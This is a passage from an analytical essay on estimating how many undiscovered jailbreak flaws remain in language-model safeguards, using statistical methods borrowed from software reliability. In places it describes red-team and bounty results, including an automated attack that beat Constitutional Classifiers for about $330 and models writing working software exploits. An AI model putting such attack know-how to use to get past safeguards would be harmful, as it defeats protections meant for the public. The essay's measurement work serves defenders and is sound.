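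Even the falling rate could reflect either fewer remaining flaws or less searching. Ozment and Schechter point out that measuring how much harder the flaws had become to find would require knowing how many people were looking, for how long and with what skill, which vulnerability reports don't include. If half as many people were examining the old code in the second half of the study, reports would have halved even with no fewer flaws left to find.

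### Browsers and Fedora

The broadest test covers 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) fitted eight models to the vulnerabilities known at one date and compared the fitted curves with the counts in later months. They repeated this as each release aged, producing 32,504 curves.

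They rated each fit as good, inconclusive or bad, counted an inconclusive fit as half a good one, and set the pass mark at 0.5. This standard was not demanding, since a model with only inconclusive fits would score exactly 0.5, but no model passed when forecasting 24 months ahead.

For browsers less than a year old, the best model was a straight line:

total found by month t = At + B

The most useful forecast for a young browser came from a straight line, which assumes that discoveries continue at the same rate forever and so gives no estimate of how many flaws remain. The exponential curve, which has the same form as Goel–Okumoto, fitted poorly from about month 15.

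For browsers between one and three years old, an S-shaped *logistic* curve did best. It levels off at a finite total. In one fit to Firefox 3.0, that total was 183 vulnerabilities. But Nguyen and Massacci explain that the curve's inventors expected discoveries to level off because people lose interest in outdated software. They say researchers had stopped looking for flaws in Firefox 2.0 and found them only while studying later versions. The 183 is therefore an estimate of how many vulnerabilities people will bother to report, like the 80 in the shrinking red team example.

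In an earlier study of 17 browser releases, *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2012) rejected a model derived from ordinary software reliability. They attributed its failure to people being more motivated to find security holes than ordinary bugs.

The number of flaws also depended on which list the analyst used. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, described one security flaw in a single advisory but three bug tracker entries, and the US national database also had three entries for it. A forecast of "ten more vulnerabilities" could therefore mean quite different things.

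In *Security Profile of Fedora*, Subramani (2014) fitted an S-shaped growth model to the early security reports for four releases of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. Subramani then forecast what the total number of reports would be several months later, giving explicit ranges that make the forecasts easier to check.

| Release | Weeks of data used | 95% range for the total | Actual total |
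|---|---|---|---|
| Fedora 15 | 1 to 12 | 46 to 118 | 275 |
| Fedora 15 | 1 to 22 | 123 to 656 | 275 |
| Fedora 15 | 1 to 24 | 169 to 130,573 | 275 |
| Fedora 15 | 1 to 36 | 303 to 539 | 275 |
| Fedora 16 | 12 to 33 | 246 to 650 | 296 |
| Fedora 17 | 10 to 34 | 249 to 728 | 216 |
| Fedora 18 | 1 to 20 | 404 to 762 | 338 |

Ranges that deserve the label "95%" should almost always contain the actual total. These did so three times out of seven, and one of the three successes had an upper limit of 130,573. That limit was so high because reports jumped from three in week 22 to 26 in week 23. More data didn't reliably help either. With 36 weeks of reports and only four weeks to go, the forecast for Fedora 15 was still too high. (Four of the seven forecasts concern the same release, so they are not independent trials.)

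The same model did much better on Fedora 15's ordinary bugs. From 28 weeks of data, it forecast a total between 6,513 and 6,824, and the actual total was 6,810. Ordinary bugs were far more numerous and reports of them were clearly declining, whereas security reports came in bursts with no obvious decline. Subramani concludes that classical models can estimate the number of remaining security problems, which seems too optimistic given how often the actual totals fell outside the forecast ranges.

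Jailbreak logs look more like the security reports, because they are small and breaks can come in bursts. All of these software forecasts used calendar time, so nobody can tell how many failed because the forecasting model was wrong and how many because people changed how hard they were looking. Jailbreak logs could support better forecasts, because a developer who runs a red team can record how many hours it spends attacking.

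### Rewards and newcomers

Attack effort is especially changeable in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, because participants choose when to start, which programme to work on and when to give up. Suppose each newcomer to a jailbreak bounty finds three flaws in the first month, one in the second and none after that. If ten people join every month, the developer receives 40 reports a month. If a better-paid programme then attracts all the newcomers, reports fall to ten the next month and zero the month after. If twenty new people then joined, they would file 60 reports in their first month, even though the safeguards had not changed.

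If the developer records when each participant joined, it can compare new attackers with old ones here too, as in the earlier check. The comparison works only if the two groups are similarly skilled, but a bigger prize may attract better attackers.

The effect of a change in reward is hard to separate from the effect of time already spent. Anthropic added prizes two days into its public test of Constitutional Classifiers, and the first full successes came several days later. The money may have drawn in stronger attackers or kept the existing ones going, but the attackers may just as easily have needed a week. Rescorla noticed a similar ambiguity in software, where discoveries of flaws sometimes rose for a while after release, perhaps because more people had begun using the program.

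Another approach uses the size of the reward as the measurement. Ozment and Schechter describe Schechter's earlier proposal for a market in undiscovered vulnerabilities, where the price would approximate the labour cost of finding one. They suggest that this cost may be more useful than a count of reports. For jailbreaks, a developer could raise the reward in steps and record the amount at which somebody claims it. That amount would still depend on how many capable people had heard of the offer and on what a criminal buyer would pay them.

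### When an hour buys more

A forecast based on a complete record of attack hours can still be wrong if attackers find a more effective method. The public test of Constitutional Classifiers produced one universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,700 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* later reported an automated attack that succeeded against the same defence. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded under similar conditions, and that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

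An attack log could record the effort in several ways. Running the attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. Developing it took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The months of development are the closest match to a time to first break. Entering $330 as the whole effort would greatly understate how hard that break was, but leaving it out would hide how little a repeat could cost someone who already had the program.

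The $330 figure also doesn't account for the safeguards around the filter. The institute ran a similar attack on OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5, using accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. It says ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after repeated flags. Both companies have since developed countermeasures, so the two prices may not apply to their current systems.

No growth model fitted to the human hours could have forecast this. The rate of one full break in 3,700 hours may have been a fair estimate for the people who took part, but it did not apply to a program that nobody had yet built.

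Tools can also gradually change how much attackers achieve with the same effort. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox and asked them to work out how to attack a copy without the patch. Each model had three tries at each stage and the same limit on how much text it could process.

| Model | Flaws it could trigger | Working exploits |
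|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. On 21 Windows flaws, it also produced eight exploits, at about $2,000 each, and no other model completed one. If effort were measured in tries or text processed, the two models would count as equal attackers, although one produced four times as many exploits as the other on Firefox.

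Xiao and colleagues compare these times with earlier attacks by people, such as the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch. The human and model times are measured differently. The 59 days are calendar time, and nobody knows how many of them the attackers spent working. The times for Mythos Preview are from its fastest successful attempts and exclude the time it spent on failed ones. The comparison between Claude models is more reliable because they had the same tasks and limits.

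The experiment also measured how quickly a model can exploit a known, already fixed flaw in a stand-alone part of Firefox. Finding an unknown flaw is a different task, and the speed-up could be larger or smaller.

Better tools can make a growth model too pessimistic. If a team works 400 hours a month on the language model with 100 flaws, each of which a tester hits once in 1,000 hours, it should find about 33 flaws in the first month, 22 in the second and 15 in the third. If a new tool then makes each hour as productive as three, the team will find 21 in the fourth month instead of the expected ten. An analyst who assumes that productivity hasn't changed will conclude that there are more flaws than it seemed, when only nine remain.

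But the pool could really have grown. A new tool may reach flaws that the old testers would never have found, however long they worked, and the earlier estimate did not include those flaws. The rise from ten to 21 could come from either cause or both.

To tell them apart, a developer could keep an old, unrepaired version of the model and its filters and try each new tool on it. If the tool finds the known flaws three times as fast as the original testers did, one hour with it counts as about three of theirs, and the developer can convert the logged hours accordingly. Any discoveries beyond what this ratio predicts would suggest that the tool can reach flaws that were previously out of reach. The ratio will probably differ between kinds of flaw, and it may be too high if the tool has learned from published accounts of the old flaws.

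## Can repeated discoveries show how many flaws are still unseen?

When several testers attack the same unrepaired version of a model, some of them will find the same flaws. Growth models ignore these repeats because they use only the first time anyone finds each flaw, but repeats help indicate how many flaws are still unseen. If 50 successful attacks all used the same three flaws, these attackers would probably not find much else, whereas there are almost certainly many more flaws to find if each attack used a different one.

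To use this information, the log has to record which flaw each success used. Suppose a developer leaves a model unrepaired for a month, receives 50 reports of successful jailbreaks and traces them to 12 flaws:

| Times reported | Flaws | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 |
| More than twice | 3 | 38 |

### Will the next success be new?

Take each of the 50 reports in turn and pretend that it arrived last. It would have revealed a new flaw in six cases, because six flaws have only one report each. The chance that the next success uses a flaw nobody has reported is therefore about

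f₁ / n = 6 / 50 = 12%

where f₁ is the number of flaws reported exactly once and n is the number of reports. This is the *Good–Turing estimator*, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes and I. J. Good published in 1953.

The 12% is a share of successes, not of attempts. If the 50 successes took 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds through a new flaw is 6 in 10,000. The 12% also gives a rough forecast of the effect of repairs. If the developer fixes all 12 known flaws and the attackers carry on as before, breaks should fall to 12% of their old rate, for example from one every 10 hours to about one every 83. The real improvement may well be smaller, because attackers who relied on a fixed flaw will start looking for others.

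### How many are left?

The usual estimate of the number of unseen flaws comes from the statistician Anne Chao. Suppose all the rare flaws are equally easy to hit, with an average of x reports each. The expected numbers of flaws with no reports, one report and two reports are then in the proportions 1 : x : x²/2, which leads to

unseen flaws = f₁² / (2f₂) = 6² / (2 × 3) = 6

where f₂ is the number of flaws reported exactly twice. If some rare flaws are harder to hit than others, the expected number unseen is higher than this, so Chao's formula gives a minimum. The developer can expect at least six more flaws, for a total of 18 or more.

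It is very hard to estimate how many more flaws there are. For example, two hypothetical models with very different numbers of flaws would produce nearly the same log. Model A has 18 flaws, of which two account for 34% of successes each and 16 for 2% each. Model B has 1,013 flaws, of which one accounts for 60% of successes, 12 for 3% each and 1,000 for 0.004% each.

| Expected after 50 reports | Model A | Model B |
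|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported once | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Flaws reported twice | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Flaws reported more often | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Chance that the next success uses a new flaw | 12% | 12% |
| Flaws still unseen | 6 | 1,001 |
| New flaws in the next 50 reports | 4 | 4 |
| New flaws in the next 5,000 reports | 6 | 184 |

Good–Turing works for both models because it estimates how often attackers will hit unseen flaws, and a thousand flaws that hardly anyone hits add little to that rate. Chao's minimum is close to the true count for model A but about 995 too low for model B. A better formula wouldn't help, because the two logs look the same.

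*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a proof that the mean squared error of Good–Turing is below 1/n, whatever the mix of common and rare species. With n = 50 reports, the typical error is therefore at most about 14 percentage points. That is large for an estimate of 12%, but estimates of the number of unseen flaws have no comparable guarantee.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example that uses a language model's answers instead of jailbreaks. The model answered one question 15 times, giving six different meanings, of which three appeared once and two appeared twice. In the paper's setup, the meanings that hadn't appeared had a combined probability of 21%, divided equally among 21 meanings. Good–Turing estimates this probability at 20%, while Chao's formula gives a minimum of 2.25 unseen meanings. Some of Good–Turing's accuracy is luck, because one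 more or one fewer meaning seen only once would have moved the estimate by nearly seven percentage points.

### Program paths as species

Böhme's paper applied these methods from ecology to *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find any that make software misbehave. Ecologists use the number of insect species they have caught only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. Böhme treats each input as an insect and the path it takes through the software's code as its species.

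Böhme uses Good–Turing to estimate an upper limit on the remaining risk when the fuzzer has found no security flaw. An input that exposed a flaw would be a new kind of input, so the next input is at least as likely to be of a new kind as it is to expose a flaw. If 1,000 out of a billion inputs each took a path that no other input took, the estimated chance that the next input exposes a flaw is at most one in a million.

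In tests on six open-source programs, the chance of finding a new path after four days varied enormously from program to program, while repeated runs on one program agreed within a factor of ten. Estimates of the total number of paths were less dependable. For libxml2, which reads XML files, Chao's estimate after four days was too low. The runs had found about 7,600 paths on average by then, and about 10,800 after 33 days. For an image-processing program, discoveries seemed to level off during the first 18 hours and then jumped, which can happen when a fuzzer tries a value that opens up a new part of the code. These tests counted paths, so they don't show how well the method limits the risk from real security flaws.

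The estimates also apply only to inputs that the fuzzer could generate. For example, a red team that writes only in English can't use its repeated discoveries to estimate how many flaws attackers could reach in other languages. Böhme's method also assumes that the chance of hitting each species stays roughly constant, but many fuzzers build on inputs that led to new discoveries, which changes those chances. This mattered less in the experiments as discoveries slowed down. Human attackers also adapt, and nothing guarantees that the effect of their adaptation will shrink in the same way.

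### An upper bound that is often too low

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) proposes using Good–Turing to decide when software is ready for release. It treats each report from a beta tester as a random draw from what users will experience. The share of reports describing a defect that nobody else reported then estimates how often users will meet a defect that testing missed. The paper argues that this rate matters more for a release than the number of defects, because one defect on the sign-in screen can affect more people than ten in an obscure menu.

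They call the estimate "a conservative upper bound" and say it errs towards overstating the risk, "never understating it". What they prove is weaker:

average of f₁/n ≥ average true share of unseen defects

Both averages are over many repetitions of the test. A developer runs the test once, and would normally expect a 95% upper bound to be at or above the truth in at least 95% of tests. Their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects falls far short of that for small samples:

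| Reports | Average estimate | Average true share | Runs where the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the supposed upper bound was below the truth in 47% of runs. The result for 100 reports is arguably worse, even though the bound failed much less often, because it was too low in nearly every run where a defect remained to be found. In about 89% of those 100-report runs, the testers had found all 20 defects, so any estimate would have been high enough. In the rest, at least one defect was missing, and each defect accounted for 5% of reports. The estimate could reach 5% only if five of the other defects had each turned up exactly once in 100 reports, which is very unlikely.

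Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error. For the log with 50 jailbreak reports, a standard approximation gives a 95% upper limit of about 23%, nearly double the original estimate of 12%.

### Copying and patching

All these estimates treat reports as independent draws from an unchanging mix of flaws, which is a poor description of people who read the same forums. Say that 30 of the 38 reports about the three most common flaws came from people copying a published method. Only 20 reports are then independent discoveries, and the chance that the next independent discovery is new rises from 12% to 6/20, or 30%. (If the developer wants to forecast all breaks and expects the copying to continue, the copies should stay in.)

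Copying can distort Chao's estimate much more. Suppose that for two of the three flaws reported twice, the second report came from a friend of the first tester. Without those two copies, eight flaws have one report and one has two, so the estimated minimum number of unseen flaws rises from 6 to 32.

Fixing flaws quickly causes a different problem. If the developer fixes a flaw on the day it is first reported, nobody can report it again. If this happens with every flaw, Good–Turing gives a 100% chance that the next success is new, which is true but useless. A bounty that pays only the first finder has a similar effect, because later finders have little reason to report the flaw. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public defect lists for this reason and recommend automatically recording how many users encountered each defect. For jailbreaks, a developer could keep an unrepaired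 copy of the model for testers and pay for duplicates as well as first reports.

### Two teams

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have used this method, called *capture–recapture*, with independent inspectors looking for faults in the same code.

Imagine that one red team finds ten flaws in a model and another finds eight, four of which are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it has also found 40% of all flaws, then

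total = 10 × 8 / 4 = 20

The teams have found 14 different flaws between them, so about six remain. With such small numbers, a rough 95% interval for the total runs from the 14 already found to about 27.

That interval assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and the estimate can be far too low when they aren't. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of a model's ten easy flaws and a 2% chance of finding each of its 100 hard ones. Each team will find ten flaws on average, and two teams will typically have six or seven in common. The formula then gives a total of about 16 flaws, when there are 110.

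The teams' methods can also make the estimate a poor guide to how many flaws the model has. Two teams running the same public toolkit may find the same ten flaws and conclude that there are no others. If one team tests only biological requests and the other only cyber requests, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula would then give an infinite total.

### Planted flaws

A developer can measure how thorough a single team is by *seeding*, which means secretly planting known flaws in a test copy of the model and counting how many the team finds. Suppose the team finds six of ten planted flaws and nine genuine ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the model had about 15 genuine flaws (9/0.6), of which about six remain unfound. With only ten planted flaws, though, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which puts the total between about 10 and 34.

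A language model's developer could plant flaws by reopening gaps it had already repaired. But somebody has already found those gaps, so they are probably easier to find than the ones nobody has found. If the team finds 60% of the planted flaws but only 20% of the genuine ones, it would estimate from its nine discoveries that there are 15 genuine flaws, when there are actually 45. Reopening a gap by retraining could also change the model's behaviour elsewhere, and testers who remember the original jailbreak would find the gap at once.

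The team may also be unable to find some planted flaws with its methods, however long it searches. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests checking this for ordinary programs by treating each planted fault as a species and estimating how many the tests could ever detect.

### What counts as one flaw?

These estimates all depend on how the developer groups the reports. Here are the same 50 reports under three definitions of a flaw, assuming that each report used different wording and that the 12 gaps fall into three broad classes of attack. When no flaw has exactly two reports, Chao's formula becomes f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.

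| Each flaw is | Flaws found | Reported once | Chance that the next is new | Minimum unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 50 | 50 | 100% | 1,225 |
| One gap that a repair would close | 12 | 6 | 12% | 6 |
| One class of attack | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. A great many wordings are left to find, and there may be no new class of attack. But a developer could choose the top row to alarm people or the bottom row to reassure them.

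*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. A few repairs might therefore stop most of FAR.AI's hundreds of recombined jailbreaks, but the number of flaws is unknown until someone makes those repairs and checks which jailbreaks still work.

A developer can check which jailbreaks share a flaw by saving every successful one and rerunning them all after each repair. Jailbreaks that stop working after the same repair belong to one flaw, though each attempt has to be repeated several times because a jailbreak may fail once by chance. Layered safeguards complicate the grouping, because closing a gap in either of two filters may stop the same jailbreak. Böhme describes a version of the method that lets an input belong to several species at once, so such a jailbreak could count towards both gaps.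 The developer should choose the grouping rule before seeing the estimates it produces.

### Finding the same secret flaw

Software security offers some evidence on how often people independently find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private group they call BUSBY. The flaws had no public fix when BUSBY found them.

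For 127 exploits with suitable records, Ablon and Bogart drew a Kaplan–Meier curve of the time until outsiders discovered and disclosed the flaw. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.5 years, half more than about five years, and a quarter more than 9.5 years. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant hazard to extend the curve and calculate the average of 6.9 years, the report's best-known result.

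They also calculated that outsiders would find 5.76% of BUSBY's stockpile in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90 days, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap in records of serious flaws reported to software makers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered |
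|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The gap between 5.76% and 12.7% comes partly from how the rates were calculated. RAND's figure is the median of yearly rates that varied widely, and the stockpile included exploits that ordinary code changes had disabled and others whose status was uncertain. The survival analysis excluded both groups and found an average life of 6.9 years. If the hazard is constant, this implies that outsiders find about 13% of the flaws in a year, very close to the 12.7% from the public records.

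The same constant hazard still implies slower rediscovery than the public records show. At that rate, outsiders would find about 3.5% of the flaws in 90 days, but in the records people had rediscovered 9.5% of Chrome's flaws and 20.2% of Android's within three months.

One likely reason is that the two studies looked at different pairs of searchers. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group with the public, and suggest that the two look for different kinds of flaw in different ways. Fuzzing, for instance, often finds different flaws than people do by studying code. Herr and colleagues counted rediscoveries by any two parties, including Google's own automated fuzzers, and parties using the same tool will tend to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues also doubt that all the rediscoveries they counted were independent, because one researcher's published success can lead others to search the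 same code.

Herr and colleagues' records could undercount or overcount rediscoveries. People mostly don't report a rediscovery once a fix is public, and a fix for open-source software may be public within a week. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, though two groups found it within days of each other. But some people report the same flaw repeatedly under different names to collect more bounties. The first version of the paper mistakenly included duplicates from Google's automated testing and repeat reports from the same person. Removing these and adding newly available records lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

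Ablon (2017) said in a talk that the ideal study would compare several private collections. For jailbreaks, attackers would have to reveal the ones they have kept secret.

Even a perfectly measured overlap would leave the number of flaws uncertain. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate of rediscovery could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. Capture–recapture would estimate a large total in both cases. A developer with two red teams could test this by having them swap methods and attack a fresh copy of the same version, without seeing each other's results. If each team then finds most of what the other had found, the low overlap came from their different methods. If they still find mostly new flaws, there are probably many more.

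## How much does a long period without a jailbreak prove?

Counting repeated discoveries doesn't help a developer whose testers have found no jailbreaks. The only number available for a calculation is T, the effort the testers spent on a fixed version of the model.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers attack a model for 300 hours without a break, and the hazard is constant. If it were 2% per hour, the chance of 300 quiet hours would be exp(−6), or about 0.25%, so 2% is hard to believe. At 1% per hour the chance would be exp(−3), or 5%. The usual 95% upper limit is the hazard at which a quiet period this long would have only a 5% chance:

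exp(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

If testers spend 300 hours without finding a jailbreak, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper limit on the hazard, or the rate of breaks, of about 3/300, or 1% per hour. They can therefore rule out only average times to a break shorter than about 100 hours, a third of the time they spent. They can't set a lower limit on the hazard above zero, because an unbreakable model would produce the same log.

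Participants in Anthropic's private bounty programme for an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which puts the average time to find one at 1,580 hours or more. The hours are uncertain, and the ends of their 90% interval give lower limits of 1,080 and 2,480 hours. One participant also obtained forbidden text by exploiting a programming error outside the classifiers. If that counts as a break, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the 1,580-hour limit drops to about 1,000 hours.

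### FAR.AI's two unbroken models

Timm and colleagues already used this rule to get their $14,200 bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing that bound by three again, as if it were the amount spent, would give about $4,700 and apply the correction twice.

The rule is easier to follow when applied to the attacks themselves. None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal against either model, so at most about 0.3% of the attacks that the toolkit generates this way are universal. But the toolkit can build more than 100 million different attacks. If the sample was representative, the result is compatible with some 300,000 universal jailbreaks against each model, though many of them would probably exploit the same few flaws. The expert's 500 attacks give a looser limit of 0.6%, but that result is arguably more reassuring because the expert's attacks succeeded 12 to 26 times as often as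 random ones against the two weaker models.

The dollar figure is also a bound on an *average*, which is unclear from FAR.AI's wording. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as the amount an attacker would "likely need to spend" to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. If the average were $14,200 and each attack had the same small chance of success, 63% of attackers would succeed before spending that much, and one in 20 before spending about $730.

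The published bound of $14,200 may be too high for an attacker who screens candidates. In the cost formula, this attacker uses 8 queries on a hopeless candidate, while an attacker who doesn't screen uses 103. The bound should therefore be much lower for the attacker who screens, but it is $14,200 for both.

### Will the next 1,000 hours be quiet too?

The rule of three doesn't give the probability that a model will survive further attack. For that, an analyst needs a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they believed about the hazard before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, tried a flat prior, which treats every possible hazard as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the updated distribution is

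p(λ) = T × exp(−λT)

and averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over it gives

P(no break in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half. A model that has gone 1,000 hours without a jailbreak has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, a 91% chance of lasting another 100, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. The flat prior also gives a 5% probability that the hazard is above 3/T, which agrees with the rule of three.

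A flat prior assigns the same probability to a hazard between 1,000 and 1,001 per hour as to one between 0 and 1. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this is unrealistic, but a standard alternative, meant to express even less knowledge, gives no usable forecast when there have been no failures.

### A billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about aircraft, where regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But an engineer starting from a flat prior would need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of another billion without failure.

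Starting with a more optimistic prior helps less than one might hope. In another of their examples, an engineer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. With one prior that gives a 50% chance after a test with no failures, the engineer must already have believed the chance was 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

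In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. It would take an average of 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. One failure would still give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

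They also checked whether reliability growth models could shorten the wait, by extrapolating the falling failure rates of six experimental programs. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from testing at much lower levels of reliability. For one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold.

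Testing can sometimes run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Jailbreak testers have a similar advantage when a program makes the attempts, since it can make a million quickly. If none succeeds, the rule of three limits the chance of success per attempt to three in a million.

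Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after 20 years and noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. In such tests, doubts about the test equipment and about whatever decides if an output is correct matter more than the length of the test. If an automated judge misses a third of successful jailbreaks at random, the limit rises from three in a million to 4.5 in a million. If it always misses one kind of jailbreak, no number of attempts can set a limit for that kind.

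Littlewood and Strigini argue that uncertainty about design faults exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They therefore disagree with some engineers who conclude from all this that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults, and with others who have cited their work to defend certifying software on good practice alone. They also reject the common claim that they set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how confident someone needs to be.

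### Evidence from outside the test

One reply to the billion-hour argument is that developers have evidence besides their test results. They know how they built the safeguards and how earlier versions fared, and they can include this knowledge in the prior.

Littlewood and Strigini accept the principle but doubt that it adds much. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and someone began with no idea how reliable the method was, the chance that it succeeds again is

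(n + 1) / (n + 2)

A developer whose last five models all met some security target could therefore be 86% confident, but not nearly certain, that the sixth will meet it too, assuming the sixth is like the others.

Layered safeguards may offer less evidence of safety than their separate miss rates suggest, because those rates can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini make the equivalent point about software written by separate teams. An input that defeats one version is probably a difficult one, and so is likelier to defeat the other too. Suppose one attack in 100 is difficult, each of two filters independently misses a tenth of the difficult ones, and neither misses any others. Each filter then misses one attack in 1,000, but both miss one in 10,000, a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their miss rates.

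### Conservative Bayesian inference

Choosing a full prior means stating a probability for every possible hazard, which few people can honestly do. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two beliefs that someone can defend. It then finds the prior that gives the worst forecast among all those that fit these beliefs.

Suppose the only belief is a probability θ that the model has no flaw that attackers like the testers could ever find. Otherwise the hazard could be anything. After T quiet hours, the chance of surviving t more is at least the smallest value, over all λ, of

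[θ + (1 − θ) × exp(−λ(T + t))] / [θ + (1 − θ) × exp(−λT)]

Very large hazards barely lower this forecast because a model with one would almost certainly have broken already, and very small hazards barely lower it because they rarely cause a break. The forecast is lowest for a hazard between these extremes. When t equals T, that minimum is 2√θ / (1 + √θ).

After 1,000 hours without a break, the forecasts are as follows. The last three rows are minimums:

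| Belief before the test | Survives 100 more hours | 1,000 more | 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% chance of no flaw | 86% | 37% | 9% |
| 50% chance of no flaw | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% chance of no flaw | 99.6% | 97% | 93% |

If θ is zero, the guaranteed chance is also zero, because a terrible model could have survived the test through extraordinary luck. Any guarantee above zero therefore requires some belief from outside the test. As the period being predicted gets longer, the minimum falls towards θ however long the test was, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on that belief.

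For language models, a high θ is hard to justify. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. If it had tested 20 systems, the formula for past projects would give a 1 in 22 chance, or about 5%, that the next one has no such flaw. The second row of the table would then apply, and its result is no better than the flat prior's.

### A bound that survives repairs

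The calculations so far apply to a version of the model that doesn't change. When testers find a flaw and the developer repairs it, the quiet period starts again from zero, so these calculations leave out all the earlier testing. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) describes a bound that uses the whole testing time, including the time before the repairs.

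Take a single flaw that testers hit at a rate of λ per hour, and assume that the developer repairs it the first time they do. The chance that it is still there after T hours is exp(−λT), so the hazard it can be expected to contribute then is

λ × exp(−λT)

After 1,000 hours, a flaw that testers hit once in 100 hours is almost certainly gone. One that they hit once in 10,000 hours is probably still there, but adds only about 0.00009 per hour. The most troublesome flaw is neither so easy that testers find it nor so hard that it hardly matters. Setting the derivative to zero puts the maximum at λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. If the model started with N flaws, then

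expected hazard after T hours ≤ N / (eT)

For 20 flaws and 1,000 hours of testing, the bound is 0.0074 breaks per hour, or about one every 136 hours. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's fuller formula, the model has at least a 75% chance of going another 40-hour week of similar attack without a break.

The six-flaw log from the growth-model example offers a quick check. It covers 112 hours. If the model began with 7.3 flaws, as Jelinski–Moranda estimated, the bound is one break every 42 hours, and that model's own forecast was 58. With Goel–Okumoto's 20.8 flaws, the bound is one every 15 hours and the forecast was about 22. The bound is more pessimistic in both cases, as it should be, but it still depends on N, which is the number that attack logs estimate so badly. (It doesn't require an exact count, since an average over the plausible values is enough.)

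The bound is pessimistic because it assumes every flaw has the worst possible hit rate. Bishop and Bloomfield later obtained a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution. However, the original bound also assumes that repairs are immediate and perfect. If a flaw typically causes three breaks before the developer removes it, the bound triples and the 136 hours fall to 45.

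It is also an average over all possible test outcomes, which matters if the test finds no jailbreaks. In that case, all 20 flaws remain, and the rule of three is the better tool because it uses the absence of jailbreaks and doesn't require N. For 1,000 hours without a jailbreak, it gives an upper limit of 0.003 per hour.

### Attackers who differ from the testers

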